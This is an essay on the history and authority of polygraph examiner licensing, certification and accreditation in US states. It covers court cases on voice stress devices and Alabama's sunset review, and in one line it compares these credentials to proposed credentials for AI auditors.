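# Polygraph Examiner Licensing, Accreditation and Standards as Sources of Authority

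## Polygraph tests, examiners and three kinds of credential

A polygraph examination is an interview in which an instrument records breathing, blood pressure and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) while a person answers yes-or-no questions. An examiner then infers from the recordings whether the person lied. American police departments test job applicants, some federal agencies test their own staff, and investigators test suspects. Many examiners hold a state license or a diploma from an accredited school, and they use standardized test formats. Their main professional body, the American Polygraph Association, dates from 1966 and has more than 2,700 members.

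Scientists have long disputed whether the test works. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that examinations about a specific incident separate lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. An examiner's credentials are therefore separate from the accuracy of the test, although the way an examination works makes the two easy to confuse.

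### One examination, step by step

Suppose that $2,000 disappears from a shop's safe, and the owner asks an employee who knew the combination to take a polygraph test. Federal law restricts testing by private employers but exempts investigations of this kind, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions* sets the rules for the session. The employee must receive written notice at least 48 hours ahead, may consult a lawyer before each phase and may stop the test at any time. Unless the employee stops it, the session must last at least ninety minutes.

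Most of the talking happens before any recording. In the pre-test interview, the examiner explains the instrument, asks about medical conditions, obtains consent, discusses the missing money, and then goes through every question with the employee. Under the federal rule, the employee must have the chance to read all the questions in advance, and the examiner may not add a new one while the instrument is running. According to the American Polygraph Association's *FAQ Sheet* (2023), the examiner and examinee negotiate the final wording.

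The interview also prepares the employee emotionally. According to the National Research Council, the examiner may use it to convince the examinee that the instrument will catch any lie, often with a demonstration. The examinee picks a number, answers "no" to each number, and then sees on the chart where the lie produced a reaction. In some versions the examiner already knows the number, for instance because the examinee drew it from a stacked deck of cards. Examiners call this an acquaintance test. The American Polygraph Association's *Standards of Practice* (2023) require one in most kinds of examination, though they do not prescribe the trick.

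The most common format is the comparison question test. It sets a relevant question, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?", against a comparison question, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" The comparison question is deliberately broad so that almost anyone would feel some unease answering "no". An employee who did not take the money can deny the theft fairly calmly and should, in theory, react more strongly to the question about small objects. The thief has more to fear from the question about the safe and should react more strongly to that. The examiner compares the two reactions because nearly everyone is nervous and no bodily response occurs only in lying. The test's weak point is its assumption about innocent people, since an honest employee who dreads a false accusation may react more strongly to the question about the safe.

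The examiner fits sensors around the chest and abdomen, electrodes on the fingers and a blood pressure cuff on the arm. A sensor in the seat detects movement. The Association's standards call for at least 20 seconds between the start of one question and the start of the next. The examiner goes through the list of questions several times, recording a chart each time.

To reach a result from the charts, the scorer in one widely used system compares the reactions to a relevant question and a comparison question on each physiological measure and assigns a number from −3 to +3. By convention, the number is negative when the relevant question drew the stronger reaction. Three relevant questions, three measures and three charts produce 27 numbers, so the total can range from −81 to +81. A total below the lower cutoff means "deception indicated", a total above the upper cutoff means "no deception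 indicated", and anything in between is inconclusive.

The National Research Council described setting these cutoffs as a policy choice, and its committee found little awareness of this among the government agencies it spoke to. The committee gave the example of a hypothetical test of fixed accuracy. With the same instrument and charts, a lenient cutoff catches 50 percent of liars and wrongly accuses 12 percent of truthful people, while a strict one catches 88 percent of liars but wrongly accuses 50 percent of truthful people.

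The examiner asks more questions after the recording, and often between charts. The examiner may tell the employee that one topic seems to be causing trouble and ask why. If the answer reveals a misunderstanding, the examiner rewords the question and runs another chart. The answer may also be an admission, which can matter more to the employer than the chart. The federal rule forbids dismissal on the chart alone, but anything the employee admits before, during or after the examination can count as the additional evidence the employer needs.

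### Where the examiner's judgment enters

Much of this sequence depends on one person's decisions. The examiner chooses the comparison questions, and according to the theory of the test, a question that is too mild gives a truthful person little reason to react, while one that is too alarming may help a liar pass. The examiner's manner also matters. Examiners told the National Research Council committee that they can influence an examinee's physiological reactions. The committee worried that an examiner could keep to the official cutoff but, by being friendlier or more hostile, produce the same effect as moving it.

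People can disagree about how to read the same polygraph charts. In 1998 the Department of Energy ordered a polygraph examination of Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist under investigation for espionage, and interpreters drew different conclusions from the results. Examiners' prior beliefs may contribute to such disagreements. In *The effects of prior expectations and outcome knowledge on polygraph examiners' decisions*, Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar manipulated what examiners expected before they read a set of charts. These expectations influenced the examiners' judgments when the charts held no clear sign of guilt or innocence.

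The same researchers obtained a different result in *The role of prior expectations in polygraph examiners decisions*. Seven experienced police examiners each tested four innocent people suspected of cheating on an aptitude test, after the researchers had led the examiners to think that two of the four were probably guilty. The examiners' final judgments showed no relationship to these expectations. This is somewhat reassuring, but 28 examinations are too few to rule out a modest effect.

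Polygraph examiners stress how much the test depends on the examiner. John E. Reid, who developed one of the standard questioning methods, titled a 1980 article in the American Polygraph Association's journal "The Diagnostic Examiner - The Life and Breath of the Polygraph". Ashcroft (2026), writing as a practitioner in *Is a Polygraph Only as Good as the Examiner?*, rejects the popular idea that the machine returns an answer like a medical scan. The American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph Frequently Asked Questions* makes its claim of high accuracy conditional on "a competent examiner who follows proper protocols". It lists poor preparation of the examinee and misread charts as causes of error, but acknowledges that an examiner can do everything correctly and still get the wrong result.

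A careless examiner can quite plausibly ruin a sound test, which is a fair reason to care about training, but it does not follow that training can make an unsound test accurate. If fear of a false accusation and fear of exposure produce the same reactions, even the most skilled examiner cannot tell them apart by reading the charts.

Interviewing skill is a separate matter, and it can produce results whether or not the charts carry any information. The National Research Council distinguishes the polygraph test, meaning the recording and its interpretation, from the polygraph examination, which also includes all the questioning around it. Some examinations end in an admission before the examiner records any charts. The committee heard many accounts of examinations that revealed serious crimes and security violations, and it did not doubt them. These accounts showed that something in the examination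 leads people to make admissions, which could be the test, the interviewer's skill or the examinee's belief that lying is futile. An examiner who has obtained many confessions may therefore sincerely believe that the test is accurate without having evidence that it is.

### Reliability, validity and false positives

Three terms help distinguish these claims. Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result, whether or not that result is right. Validity is how well the results match the truth, here whether the person lied. A false positive is a truthful person whom the examiner judges deceptive.

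In a hypothetical group of 100 examinees, 50 lied and 50 told the truth. Two scorers work separately through all the charts and agree on every verdict, so the scoring is perfectly reliable. Both judge 40 of the 50 liars and 25 of the 50 truthful people deceptive. They are therefore wrong about 35 people, the 10 liars who passed and the 25 truthful people who failed. Those 25 are false positives, and the false positive rate is 25 out of 50, or 50 percent. Two competent scorers can make identical mistakes because they apply the same rule, and the 25 truthful people really did react more strongly to the relevant questions.

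Agreement between scorers is also a narrow kind of reliability, because it does not show whether a second examiner, with different comparison questions and a different manner, would have obtained similar charts from the same person. The National Research Council found that discussions of agreement between examiners dealt almost exclusively with the scoring of charts.

Counting false positives also requires agreement on what the test is meant to detect. Among the first 2,000 people in a Department of Energy screening program, 85 showed reactions that called for more testing, and officials cleared all of them after they admitted minor security infractions. Assuming none of them was hiding something worse, those 85 were false positives if the program was meant to detect serious breaches, but correct results if it was meant to detect any infraction. The committee had repeatedly heard, however,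 that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some infraction, so under the broader definition the test may have missed many people who passed. The committee saw no stable agreement on the target in any organization that used polygraph screening.

Besides a good score in one set of trials, the committee wanted a tested explanation of why the method works. Without that explanation, it is hard to know whether results from, say, staged thefts in a laboratory will hold for other people in other settings.

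### License, certification and accreditation

The credentials that examiners hold differ in who grants them, who receives them and what happens to those who lack them.

| Credential | Who grants it | Who receives it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | A government, usually a state | A person | The person may not lawfully practice there |
| Certification | Usually a private body, sometimes a state | A person | The person may practice but may not use the certified title |
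| Accreditation | An outside body that sets standards for organizations | A school, laboratory or other organization | The organization can usually still operate, but without that recognition |

Everyday usage often confuses these credentials. A credential is a license if the law forbids practice without it, whatever its name. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who needs the certificate before working in certain facilities and so in effect holds a license. The same caution applies to polygraph examiners, since the Association describes state laws as requiring "licensure or certification".

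Employers can require a certification even when the law does not. In 2018 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Professional certifications and occupational licenses*, 87 percent of employed people with a license said their job required it, and 60 percent of those with only a certification said the same. Accreditation can also affect individuals indirectly. A polygraph school's 2016 advertisement in the American Polygraph Association's magazine listed completion of an accredited program as one of several prerequisites for membership. Some states require certain organizations to be accredited. A 2009 National Academies report on forensic science listed New York, Oklahoma and Texas as requiring accreditation of forensic laboratories, while elsewhere it remained voluntary.

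All three credentials tend to rest on the assumption that the service is valuable. The National Governors Association gives public safety and adequate quality as the main rationale for licensing, and it cites Nebraska's four conditions for when a license is the right choice. The work must be potentially harmful enough to justify restricting entry, practitioners must work largely unsupervised, the law must be able to define the work clearly, and the general public must not ordinarily perform the tasks. None of these conditions concerns whether the service works. That omission may do little harm in dentistry, but it matters in polygraph testing because whether the tests work is disputed.

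A panel of presidential science advisers, PCAST, addressed this gap in 2016 for fingerprints, bite marks and similar forensic comparisons. It distinguished foundational validity, which means that studies have shown a method to be accurate at a measured rate, from validity as applied, which means that a practitioner used the method properly. It concluded that certification, accreditation, standardized protocols and codes of ethics cannot substitute for evidence of foundational validity. PCAST did not assess the polygraph, but the same distinction applies. Each credential can certify a person's training, conduct or procedure, but none by itself shows that the test detects lies. The question is how such credentials gained authority with legislators, courts and employers anyway. A related question is whether the credentials being designed for AI auditors, who check developers' systems and practices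 from outside, and for people who test AI systems for honesty could gain authority in the same way.

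## How states came to license polygraph examiners

Kentucky appears to have passed the first state licensing law for polygraph examiners in 1962. By then, Americans had used the polygraph in criminal investigations for about forty years, and some employers had used it to test their workers since the 1940s. Examiners learned the trade from rival teachers who disagreed about what a polygraph examination was.

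### Larson, Keeler and Reid

John Larson, a policeman in Berkeley, California, with a doctorate in physiology, built the prototype of the modern polygraph in 1921. It continuously recorded blood pressure and breathing while a suspect answered questions. In *The Lie Detectors* (Rorotoko, 2009), a summary of his 2007 book, the historian Ken Alder writes that Larson soon tried it in a case of theft at a college sorority and showed that it could help extract a confession. Larson's chief, August Vollmer, was campaigning for a more humane police force. According to a review of Alder's book in American Scientist (2007), Vollmer wanted Larson to validate the instrument scientifically while Leonarde Keeler, the teenage son of a friend, improved it mechanically.

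The two men soon went separate ways. Larson published in scientific journals, worked on standard interview procedures and doubted that test results belonged in court. Keeler patented his machine, controlled who could buy it and marketed it to businesses and government, but did not systematically submit his method to other scientists for review. According to the National Research council, which drew on Alder's earlier research, one of Keeler's largest contracts began in 1946, when he started testing all 690 employees of a company at the Oak Ridge nuclear facility. Many lost their jobs, and the program ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion.

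Keeler also sold training. He had taught individual examiners since at least 1939, and in 1948 he opened a formal course in Chicago. Students could take a two-week orientation for $30 a week or a six-week course that led to a certificate, although Keeler told them that proficiency took at least a year of supervised casework.

A few miles away, John Reid ran a competing school. Reid had worked at the same Chicago crime laboratory as Keeler, and in 1947 he published the method that grew into the comparison question test. His course lasted at least six months and included supervised examinations of real people. Keeler's school taught testing and interrogation as one activity, and its teachers believed an examiner could interpret a reaction only by discussing it with the examinee. Reid wanted a fixed sequence of questions, charts that a colleague could read independently, and no interrogation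 until the charts indicated deception. His method suited licensing much better because it gave state boards a procedure to test applicants on, and a personal knack for getting confessions is very hard to test.

### Alder's history and Horvath's reply

Alder gives two reasons why the lie detector caught on in the United States. He told WTTW (2023), a Chicago public broadcaster, that American police were notably corrupt, so the machine looked like a tool of reform. Americans also had a habit of using apparently objective instruments, such as the IQ test, to settle contentious social problems. He thinks the objectivity was largely a façade. In his account for Rorotoko, Keeler's greatest innovation was a set of questioning techniques that induced people to confess. Alder argues that because those techniques worked best when nothing constrained the examiner, examiners prospered as "consummate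 antiprofessionals" and adopted "only cursory standards".

Frank Horvath, a Michigan State University researcher who had trained and worked at Reid's school, replied to Alder in *Is the Lie Detector an American Obsession?* (Horvath, 2008). He called Alder's book the best work on the field in a long time and urged examiners to read it, but accused Alder of two serious errors: treating Keeler's style as the whole of polygraph testing, which left out Reid's school, and calling lie detection peculiarly American. Examiners had worked in Poland since at least the 1950s, and the number in Russia grew from perhaps fewer than ten in 1991 to many hundreds.

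The complaint about Reid is strong, particularly for the history of licensing, because Reid campaigned for one of the first licensing laws. The growth abroad is weaker evidence against Alder because it came mostly after the period he wrote about, and Horvath concedes that the claim may well have been true of the early years. Horvath and Alder are closer on standards than they first appear. Horvath replied to the charge of cursory standards that examiners had "made some inroads" and still had a lot to do.

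### A bill in Congress and the founding of the Association

In 1963 Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, introduced a bill to outlaw the polygraph, and congressional hearings followed. Brisentine, an Army polygraph examiner who wrote about the episode in the late 1970s, thought Gallagher had unintentionally helped examiners. By Brisentine's account, most examiners answered to nobody before the hearings. They ran the test, read their own charts, gave the investigator the result and filed the papers away. The threat of a ban prompted them to begin validity research, raise their standards and unite.

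Several smaller bodies merged in August 1966 to form the American Polygraph Association. Brisentine names three, while Horvath (2019), in *Chicago*, counts five. According to Horvath, Reid was a dominant force in the merger but joined it reluctantly, because he thought every trainee should have a college degree. Other supporters promised him that the new body would require one after a short period in which investigative experience could substitute.

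Brisentine lists the Association's founding aims as better education, training and instruments, and the advancement of the field "through licensing and regulation". The Association later supported licensing bills in most states. It also tightened its own rules, adding a written and oral entrance examination in 1974 and stricter requirements for training schools in 1976.

### The spread of licensing laws

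Clarence Romig, a criminologist at Indiana State University, surveyed state polygraph laws for the journal of the American Polygraph Association (1977). He found 21 states that licensed examiners and 16 that restricted employers from making the test a condition of getting or keeping a job. He gives the second figure as 15 in one place, but 16 must be right. He lists 16 states by name, and only that figure fits his total of 34 states with polygraph laws, since three states had laws of both kinds.

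| Years | First licensing law | Restriction on employers |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1966 | Kentucky (1962); Illinois, New Mexico (1963); North Dakota, Texas (1965) | Massachusetts (1959); California, Oregon (1963); Alaska, Rhode Island (1964); Washington (1965); Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey (1966) |
| 1967–1969 | Arkansas, Florida (1967); Georgia, Mississippi, Virginia (1968); Nevada (1969) | Pennsylvania (1969) |
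| 1970–1977 | Alabama, Oklahoma (1971); Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina, South Carolina (1972); Utah (1973); Oregon, Vermont (1975); Arizona (1976) | Montana (1974); Michigan (1975) |
| Date missing or vague | None | Connecticut (after 1966); Hawaii, Idaho, Minnesota |

Romig gives two dates for a few states, and the earlier one is presumably the date of the original law. Other evidence supports several of the early dates. New Mexico's entry cites the laws of 1963, and a Texas court upheld the Texas statute in 1966. Romig is the only source for Kentucky's 1962 date, although it agrees with Horvath's statement that Illinois was the second state to license examiners.

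The number of licensing states kept growing for some years. *Polygraphs in Employment* (Zafran and Stickle, 1984), a law review survey, listed 28 licensing states and 22 that restricted employers. Seven states appear on both lists, compared with three on Romig's. The number of restricting states depends on how restriction is defined, and *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry* (Liddicoat, 1985), a report for Congress, put it at 32. By 2020, shortly before Texas repealed its licensing law, the number of licensing states had reportedly fallen to 25.

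### Protecting the public

Legislators and judges usually justified licensing as protection for the people who took the test. In 1980 the staff of a Florida Senate committee considered replacing the state's license with voluntary certification, but decided that an unqualified examiner could do too much harm. Zafran and Stickle argued that if the test depends above all on the person giving it, as examiners themselves claimed, then a state without a license exposes its citizens to a known danger. They added that the standards in a licensing law might give an employee harmed by a bad examination some basis for a lawsuit.

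Poor training was a problem. Liddicoat reported that most examiners were not considered fully qualified. To qualify, an examiner needed a degree or long investigative experience, and had to graduate from a polygraph school and pass a competency examination. All 21 statutes in Romig's survey addressed some risks by excluding applicants with certain criminal convictions and letting the state revoke licenses.

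Other provisions don't fit this explanation well. Fifteen of the 21 laws had a grandfather clause, which lets people already in an occupation stay in it without meeting some or all of the new entry requirements. If poorly trained examiners were the danger, these clauses let many of them keep working. Several laws also exempted police examiners, who tested people whose liberty was at stake. Eighteen of the 21 states had no law against employers requiring the test. In Texas, for example, a job applicant could expect a licensed examiner, but no state statute stopped a private company from rejecting anyone who refused the test.

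The Department of Defense relied on its examiners' results, and its 1976 rules required a college degree, two years of investigative experience, a fourteen-week course and at least six months of supervised work. By comparison, only 17 of the 28 licensing states in Zafran and Stickle's survey asked for a degree, and 14 of those accepted several years of experience instead.

### Protecting examiners from competition

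Practitioners of many occupations have sought licensing to keep competitors out, and there are signs that polygraph examiners did too. One sign is the use of grandfather clauses, which exempt examiners already in business from new requirements. Another is Reid's role in the Illinois law, which Horvath credits largely to his efforts. The law required a degree, six months of supervised training and a state examination. Reid's school offered a six-month program under a state internship license that led to that examination, whereas Keeler's certificate course had taken six weeks. Horvath sees this as devotion to high standards, and he may be right, but the law also favored the kind of training that Reid sold.

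Examiners later used the Illinois law against a competitor. The Illinois Polygraph Society sued a man who used a voice stress device to detect deception and had no license. He argued that the statute gave polygraph examiners a "monopolistic special privilege". The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1980 and held that the state could reasonably set minimum standards for equipment.

Even so, competition explains only part of the history. A grandfather clause may reflect legislators' reluctance to put people out of work, and it can win the support of practitioners who would otherwise oppose a bill. Licensing also did not obviously restrict the supply of tests. Zafran and Stickle cite estimates of 200,000 to 300,000 employment tests in 1965 and more than a million a year by the early 1980s. The later figure is rough because it assumes that each of about 7,000 examiners gave one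 test a day, and the number might have risen faster without licensing.

### Seeking legitimacy under threat

In November 1977 Senator Birch Bayh held hearings on a bill to ban polygraph testing by private employers. The American Polygraph Association opposed the bill, and its representatives cited the 21 state licensing laws as evidence that a ban was unnecessary. They testified that if any federal action was warranted, the Association would support "the federal licensing of polygraph examiners".

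Employers who bought the tests made similar arguments. The American Trucking Associations asked the senators to consider standards for examinations instead of ending them. Perry Drug Stores, a chain that screened all its employees every year, wanted regulation left to the states and praised Michigan's law. When the House considered a similar ban in 1985, opponents again favored state laws to ensure proper licensing, according to a summary from the Office of Justice Programs. Examiners therefore had allies who wanted to keep using the test, though they cared little about competition among examiners.

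The dates support this explanation for most of the laws, but not for the earliest. Kentucky passed its licensing law a year before Gallagher's bill, and Romig dates only one state's restriction, that of Massachusetts, before Kentucky's law. Local campaigns like Reid's and concern about untrained examiners better explain the first few statutes. The other 16 laws in Romig's survey came after the Association's founding. By then at least nine states had restricted employers, Congress had held hearings, and examiners had a national body promoting licenses.

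Licensing had mixed results as a defense against restrictions. Michigan licensed examiners in 1972, and by 1975 the same act also restricted employers. Nine states on Zafran and Stickle's licensing list were not on Romig's, and five of those nine also restricted employers.

A state could also license examiners because it distrusted the test, and examiners could then present the license as a sign of trust. Romig wrote that the growing number of licenses reflected "increased confidence among the public and their legislators". The Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's license for nearly the opposite reason. It found that there was still enough doubt about lie-detection instruments and the people who used them to justify minimum standards.

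Examiners kept defending their licenses long after the campaigns of the 1970s. In November 2020, when Texas was considering repeal, the Texas Association of Polygraph Examiners (2020) voted unanimously to keep the licensing law and a body to enforce it. It told the state that without them Texans would no longer be assured of minimum education, adequate instruments and ethical treatment. The vote is compatible with all three motives, and many examiners probably had more than one.

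### Two theories of how occupations gain standing

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the sociologist Harold Wilensky described how occupations typically become professions. People start doing the work full time, then set up training schools, form an association, seek legal protection for their work and adopt a formal code of ethics.

Polygraph examiners took most of these steps in roughly this order. Keeler had his own firm by 1939 and a formal course by 1948, and the national association and the licensing laws followed in the 1960s. Five states passed their laws before the Association existed, but this is a minor departure because smaller examiners' groups were already active. Examiners' education fits the sequence less well. In Wilensky's account, training schools that start outside universities eventually form ties with them and develop research and academic degrees. Reid's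 school became a state-approved college with a master's program, but it later closed. In 2008 Horvath still described the field as short of people with advanced academic credentials, and more than 80 percent of examiners had some direct affiliation with law enforcement.

Wilensky's sequence also reveals little about whether an occupation's methods work. Kentucky, Illinois and New Mexico had already passed licensing laws by the time of the 1964 hearings. Brisentine, who firmly believed in the polygraph, acknowledged that there had been no extensive validity studies before those hearings.

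John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) helps to explain how that could happen. They argued that organizations often adopt structures that society regards as proper and rational, whether or not these improve results. Looking legitimate helps an organization attract resources and survive. The organization may also keep its formal structure loosely connected to its daily work and avoid close evaluation of its results. Schools, entrance examinations and licenses were familiar marks of a respectable occupation, and examiners pursued them while politicians were trying to abolish much of their business. Brisentine wrote openly that the response to Gallagher's bill had helped to stop opponents from "putting the polygraph examiner out of business".

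The theory was written for organizations, however, and an occupation of scattered practitioners is more loosely organized. It also gives too little weight to what some examiners did after the hearings. They carried out research, and from 1965 the Army had four examiners review the charts of every examination without knowing the original examiner's verdict. This changed daily practice as well as appearances. Brisentine reports that inconclusive results fell from 8 percent to less than 1 percent, although more definite verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

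Zafran and Stickle supported licensing but worried about how it affected people's view of the test. They argued that a state should register a profession only if its methods are basically sound, and that without that foundation the standards gave the polygraph "a deceiving aura of validity". They cited evidence that businesses were more likely to require the test in states with licensing and training laws. Licensing may have encouraged those businesses to use the test, or states where testing was already common may have been more likely to regulate it.

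## What a license requires and which devices it excludes

Alabama has licensed polygraph examiners since 1971. A legislative committee periodically considers whether to keep the board that issues the licenses, a process called sunset review. For the 2026 review, the Alabama Department of Examiners of Public Accounts' *Sunset Report Polygraph Examiners Board* (2026) covers the board's rules, exam results, complaints and finances from October 2021 to September 2025.

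About 120 people held a license in February 2026. Giving a polygraph examination without one is a misdemeanor, even for police employees, and can bring a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in jail. An unlicensed examiner also cannot sue a client over an unpaid fee.

### What Alabama checks

Applicants must be at least 21 and either US citizens or lawfully present in the country. The other requirements mostly concern character, training and equipment.

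| Requirement | What it bears on | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of honesty and moral fitness; no conviction for a felony or a misdemeanor involving moral turpitude; fingerprint check | Character | The applicant has no disqualifying criminal record |
| A bachelor's degree, or five consecutive years of investigative work just before applying | General education or experience | The applicant has studied something or investigated something, not necessarily with a polygraph |
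| An approved polygraph course and at least six months as a supervised intern | Training | The applicant has learned the accepted method and practiced it under a licensed examiner |
| An examination that the board gives and grades | Training, and possibly accuracy | The applicant knows what the board thinks an examiner should know |
| A $5,000 bond or insurance policy | Compensation | Some money exists to pay a person who wins a lawsuit over an examiner's wrongful acts |
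| An instrument that records heart activity, breathing and skin conductance | Equipment | The examiner collects at least these three kinds of data |
| Twelve hours of continuing education a year | Training | The examiner has attended classes |

License applicants don't have to show how often their verdicts match the truth. The closest requirement is an examination that by law tests their competency, but the board decides what that involves. The examination seems to include reading charts, since one licensee complained that candidates still had to review them on paper, which examiners rarely use now. Another wrote that the written test looked as if it came from a typewriter and covered very little of what polygraph school had taught.

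The statute does not require the board to use charts from cases whose true answers it knows and to count each candidate's errors, which would make this part of the examination a proficiency test. A candidate who correctly applies the scoring rules to the chart of a frightened but truthful person may reach the wrong verdict and still deserve to pass.

Between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, 32 of the 33 candidates who took the examination passed. The polygraph schools may prepare their students well, or the examination may be easy. The pass rate alone does not show which is true, and knowing would not establish how well the graduates detect lies.

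The board has even less opportunity to find this out after it grants a license. Examiners renew their licenses every year and can renew a lapsed license within six months without retaking the examination. Under the continuing education law, the program "may not include testing or examination of the licensees in any manner". An employer may review its own examiners' work, but one licensee who replied to the department's survey knew of no established quality control review of polygraph examinations in Alabama.

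### Who sits on the board, and what it does about complaints

The governor appoints the board's five voting members, all of whom must be working polygraph examiners with at least four years in the profession. Three come from law enforcement and two from commercial practice. A lawyer and a psychologist or psychiatrist advise them but cannot vote, and the law reserves no seat for a member of the public.

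Practitioners can readily recognize when a colleague has skipped the consent procedure or misread a chart. They have a conflict of interest when evidence suggests that the test itself is weak, because they earn their living from giving it. The psychologist is probably the participant most likely to know the research on psychological testing, but has no vote. The law also does not require the board to evaluate the polygraph.

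The board's only employee is a retired state worker who comes in part-time for $16.70 an hour. The board spent about $20,500 in fiscal year 2025, less than it collected in license fees.

The board received four complaints in four years. It revoked one examiner's license, suspended another's, referred a third case to the state's criminal investigators and found the fourth complaint unfounded. On average, each took 112 business days to resolve.

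These cases are the best evidence in Alabama's records that licensing protects people. A professional association can only expel a bad examiner, but the state can stop that person from practicing. That power also gives some force to rules that protect examinees. The board can discipline an examiner who fails to tell examinees that the test is voluntary or to explain what it involves, refuses to give them their results on request, or willfully writes a false report.

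It can also act against incompetence, which might cover an examiner who repeatedly performed the procedure badly. The listed grounds do not include an honest but wrong verdict reached by the accepted method.

Errors can be common even when complaints are few, because a truthful person who fails often cannot prove the result wrong and a liar who passes has no reason to complain. The process may also deter some people, since the board does not accept anonymous complaints and requires a notarized form that is not available online.

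### How other states differ

States have combined these requirements differently. According to Zafran and Stickle, Michigan was the only state in 1984 that required a degree in a "suitable" subject, but, like Maine and North Carolina, it set no standards for the instrument. Eighteen of the licensing states required an internship, usually of six months.

Vermont requires less formal education than Alabama. Under the Vermont Statutes' *Qualifications for license* (2011), an examiner needs good character, a clean record, an approved course and six months of internship or other approved training, but no degree or investigative experience. Around 1980, its rules also required interns to submit five of their first fifteen examinations for review. This came closer to checking accuracy than anything in Alabama's statute, because someone looked at real work. However, a reviewer who doesn't know whether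 the examinee lied can judge only whether the intern followed the method. The reviews may also seldom have happened in practice, since Vermont had not yet set up an internship program.

### How defining the instrument shuts out rivals

The equipment requirement in a licensing law has had large commercial consequences. It excludes competitors when the law defines the occupation broadly and the instrument narrowly.

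A 1963 Illinois law required a license for anyone who used any device to question people in order to detect deception. It also required these examiners to use an instrument that permanently and simultaneously recorded heart activity and breathing. The polygraph was the only instrument on the market that did so. Examiners could use other sensors only in addition to it.

The polygraph's main rival was voice stress analysis, which is supposed to detect deception from the sound of the voice. In theory, the voice contains inaudible tremors that change under stress. An early device, the Psychological Stress Evaluator (PSE), turned recorded speech into a chart for an analyst to read, without a cuff or electrodes. The PSE went on sale in 1970, seven years after the Illinois law, so legislators cannot have written the rule to keep it out, but polygraph examiners found the rule useful once the PSE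 arrived.

### Illinois Polygraph Society v. Pellicano

The Illinois Polygraph Society sued Anthony Pellicano, a competitor who offered deception tests using only the PSE and had never applied for a license. Two licensed examiners joined the suit, and the plaintiffs said he was reducing their income. One of their lawyers, Fred Inbau, had written a standard polygraph textbook with John Reid.

One director of the state's licensing department had thought an examiner who used the PSE without a polygraph could lose their license, but a later director thought the opposite. The department had sued Pellicano, but it dropped the case after the later director called banning the PSE's use without a polygraph an unreasonable restraint of trade.

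Pellicano won the first appeal, *Illinois Polygraph Society v. Pellicano* (1979), in which the Appellate Court of Illinois held that the instrument rule gave polygraph operators an unconstitutional monopoly. The judges read the law as allowing an examiner to attach a polygraph, ignore its results and rely entirely on the PSE, which made the compulsory polygraph pointless. They added that the legislature had not tried to evaluate the polygraph's reliability when it wrote the law. They also thought the rule would discourage better inventions, and suggested that the state could instead license anyone competent in an adequate technique.

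The Illinois Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Illinois Polygraph Soc'y v. Pellicano* (1980). It began by reading the law differently: an examiner had to take the polygraph's results into account as well as record them, so the requirement had a purpose.

The court then reasoned that the state could set a minimum standard, even one that favored the polygraph, because the legislature had itself cast doubt on lie detectors by barring their results from criminal trials. A common standard would also limit inconsistent results from devices that measured different things. Examiners who wanted to use voice analysis could add it to the required recordings.

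This is fairly persuasive as legal reasoning. The court had to decide only whether the legislature had a reasonable basis for its rule, not whether the polygraph worked, and judges normally give legislators considerable freedom in such cases.

It is much weaker as an argument for the polygraph. Doubt about lie detectors in general is a reason to regulate all of them, but not to choose one over another. The court's concern for consistency does favor a single instrument, but any single instrument would do. Consistency is also a matter of reliability, not validity.

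### Heisse v. Vermont

In December 1980, the same month as the Illinois ruling, federal Chief Judge Holden upheld a similar law in *Heisse v. Vermont* for partly different reasons. John Heisse was an ear, nose and throat doctor who had conducted about 700 examinations with the PSE. He and eleven others, all of whom preferred the voice device, had applied for Vermont licenses in 1978. One of them was a co-inventor of the PSE who already held polygraph licenses in Florida and Virginia.

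The state rejected all twelve applications because the attorney general's office had concluded that the law did not allow it to license PSE users. The device did not meet the minimum requirements for instruments; the applicants' qualifications were not at issue. A bill to include the PSE had passed the state senate that year, with support from members of the State Police, but it never got out of committee in the house.

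Holden gave two reasons for upholding the law. The first was that scientists disagreed about the PSE, whereas the polygraph had wider acceptance and a longer history. "More importantly", in his words, someone could use the PSE on people without their knowledge. An analyst can run a recorded conversation through a voice device, whereas a polygraph test requires a blood pressure cuff on the person's arm. Heisse testified that he had used the PSE covertly at least once, and he had also analyzed recordings of witnesses before Congress.

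The privacy concern is the better reason, because it applies whether or not either device is accurate. Still, Vermont could have dealt with it by banning covert tests, as Illinois later did for police. The Illinois General Assembly's *Registration or license required; exceptions* allows trained officers to use voice stress analysis in criminal investigations if the subject consents in writing, and makes secret use illegal.

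After losing, Heisse asked Judge Holden to add detailed findings from studies that compared the two devices. Holden refused because he considered such comparisons a matter for the legislature, and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Heisse v. State of Vermont* (1981). In constitutional cases, courts ordinarily defer to the legislature on whether a device works, but the legislature may never have looked into it. The appellate judges in Illinois thought that this had happened there.

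### Alabama's 2024 amendment

Alabama long excluded voice devices as well. By 1980 its attorney general had issued an opinion that nobody could lawfully use the PSE or similar devices there. In 2024 the legislature added a definition of "polygraph device" through Act 2024-383. Such a device must record heart activity, breathing and skin conductance, and the definition expressly excludes computer voice stress analysis equipment.

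Many polygraph examiners regard the change as a defeat, although it looks at first like another victory for them. The law now bans any "polygraph device" that fails to meet the minimum requirements, and it requires a license for "polygraph examinations". A voice stress analyzer is by definition not a polygraph device, so its operator can argue that neither rule applies. Read literally, the equipment ban covers almost nothing, because an instrument that does not record the three measures is not a polygraph device.

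The board disagreed in its July 2026 reply to the sunset review, maintaining that anyone who conducts examinations to detect deception needs a license and that voice stress equipment does not meet the legal standard. The amended wording seems to support the other reading, but a court might consider the law's original purpose and side with the board.

In practice, the board has been unable to stop competition from voice stress equipment. It reported that many Alabama police agencies had bought the equipment and were using it. Years of meetings with officials had achieved little. The board said that its enforcement powers were limited and that legal compliance had increasingly become a political question.

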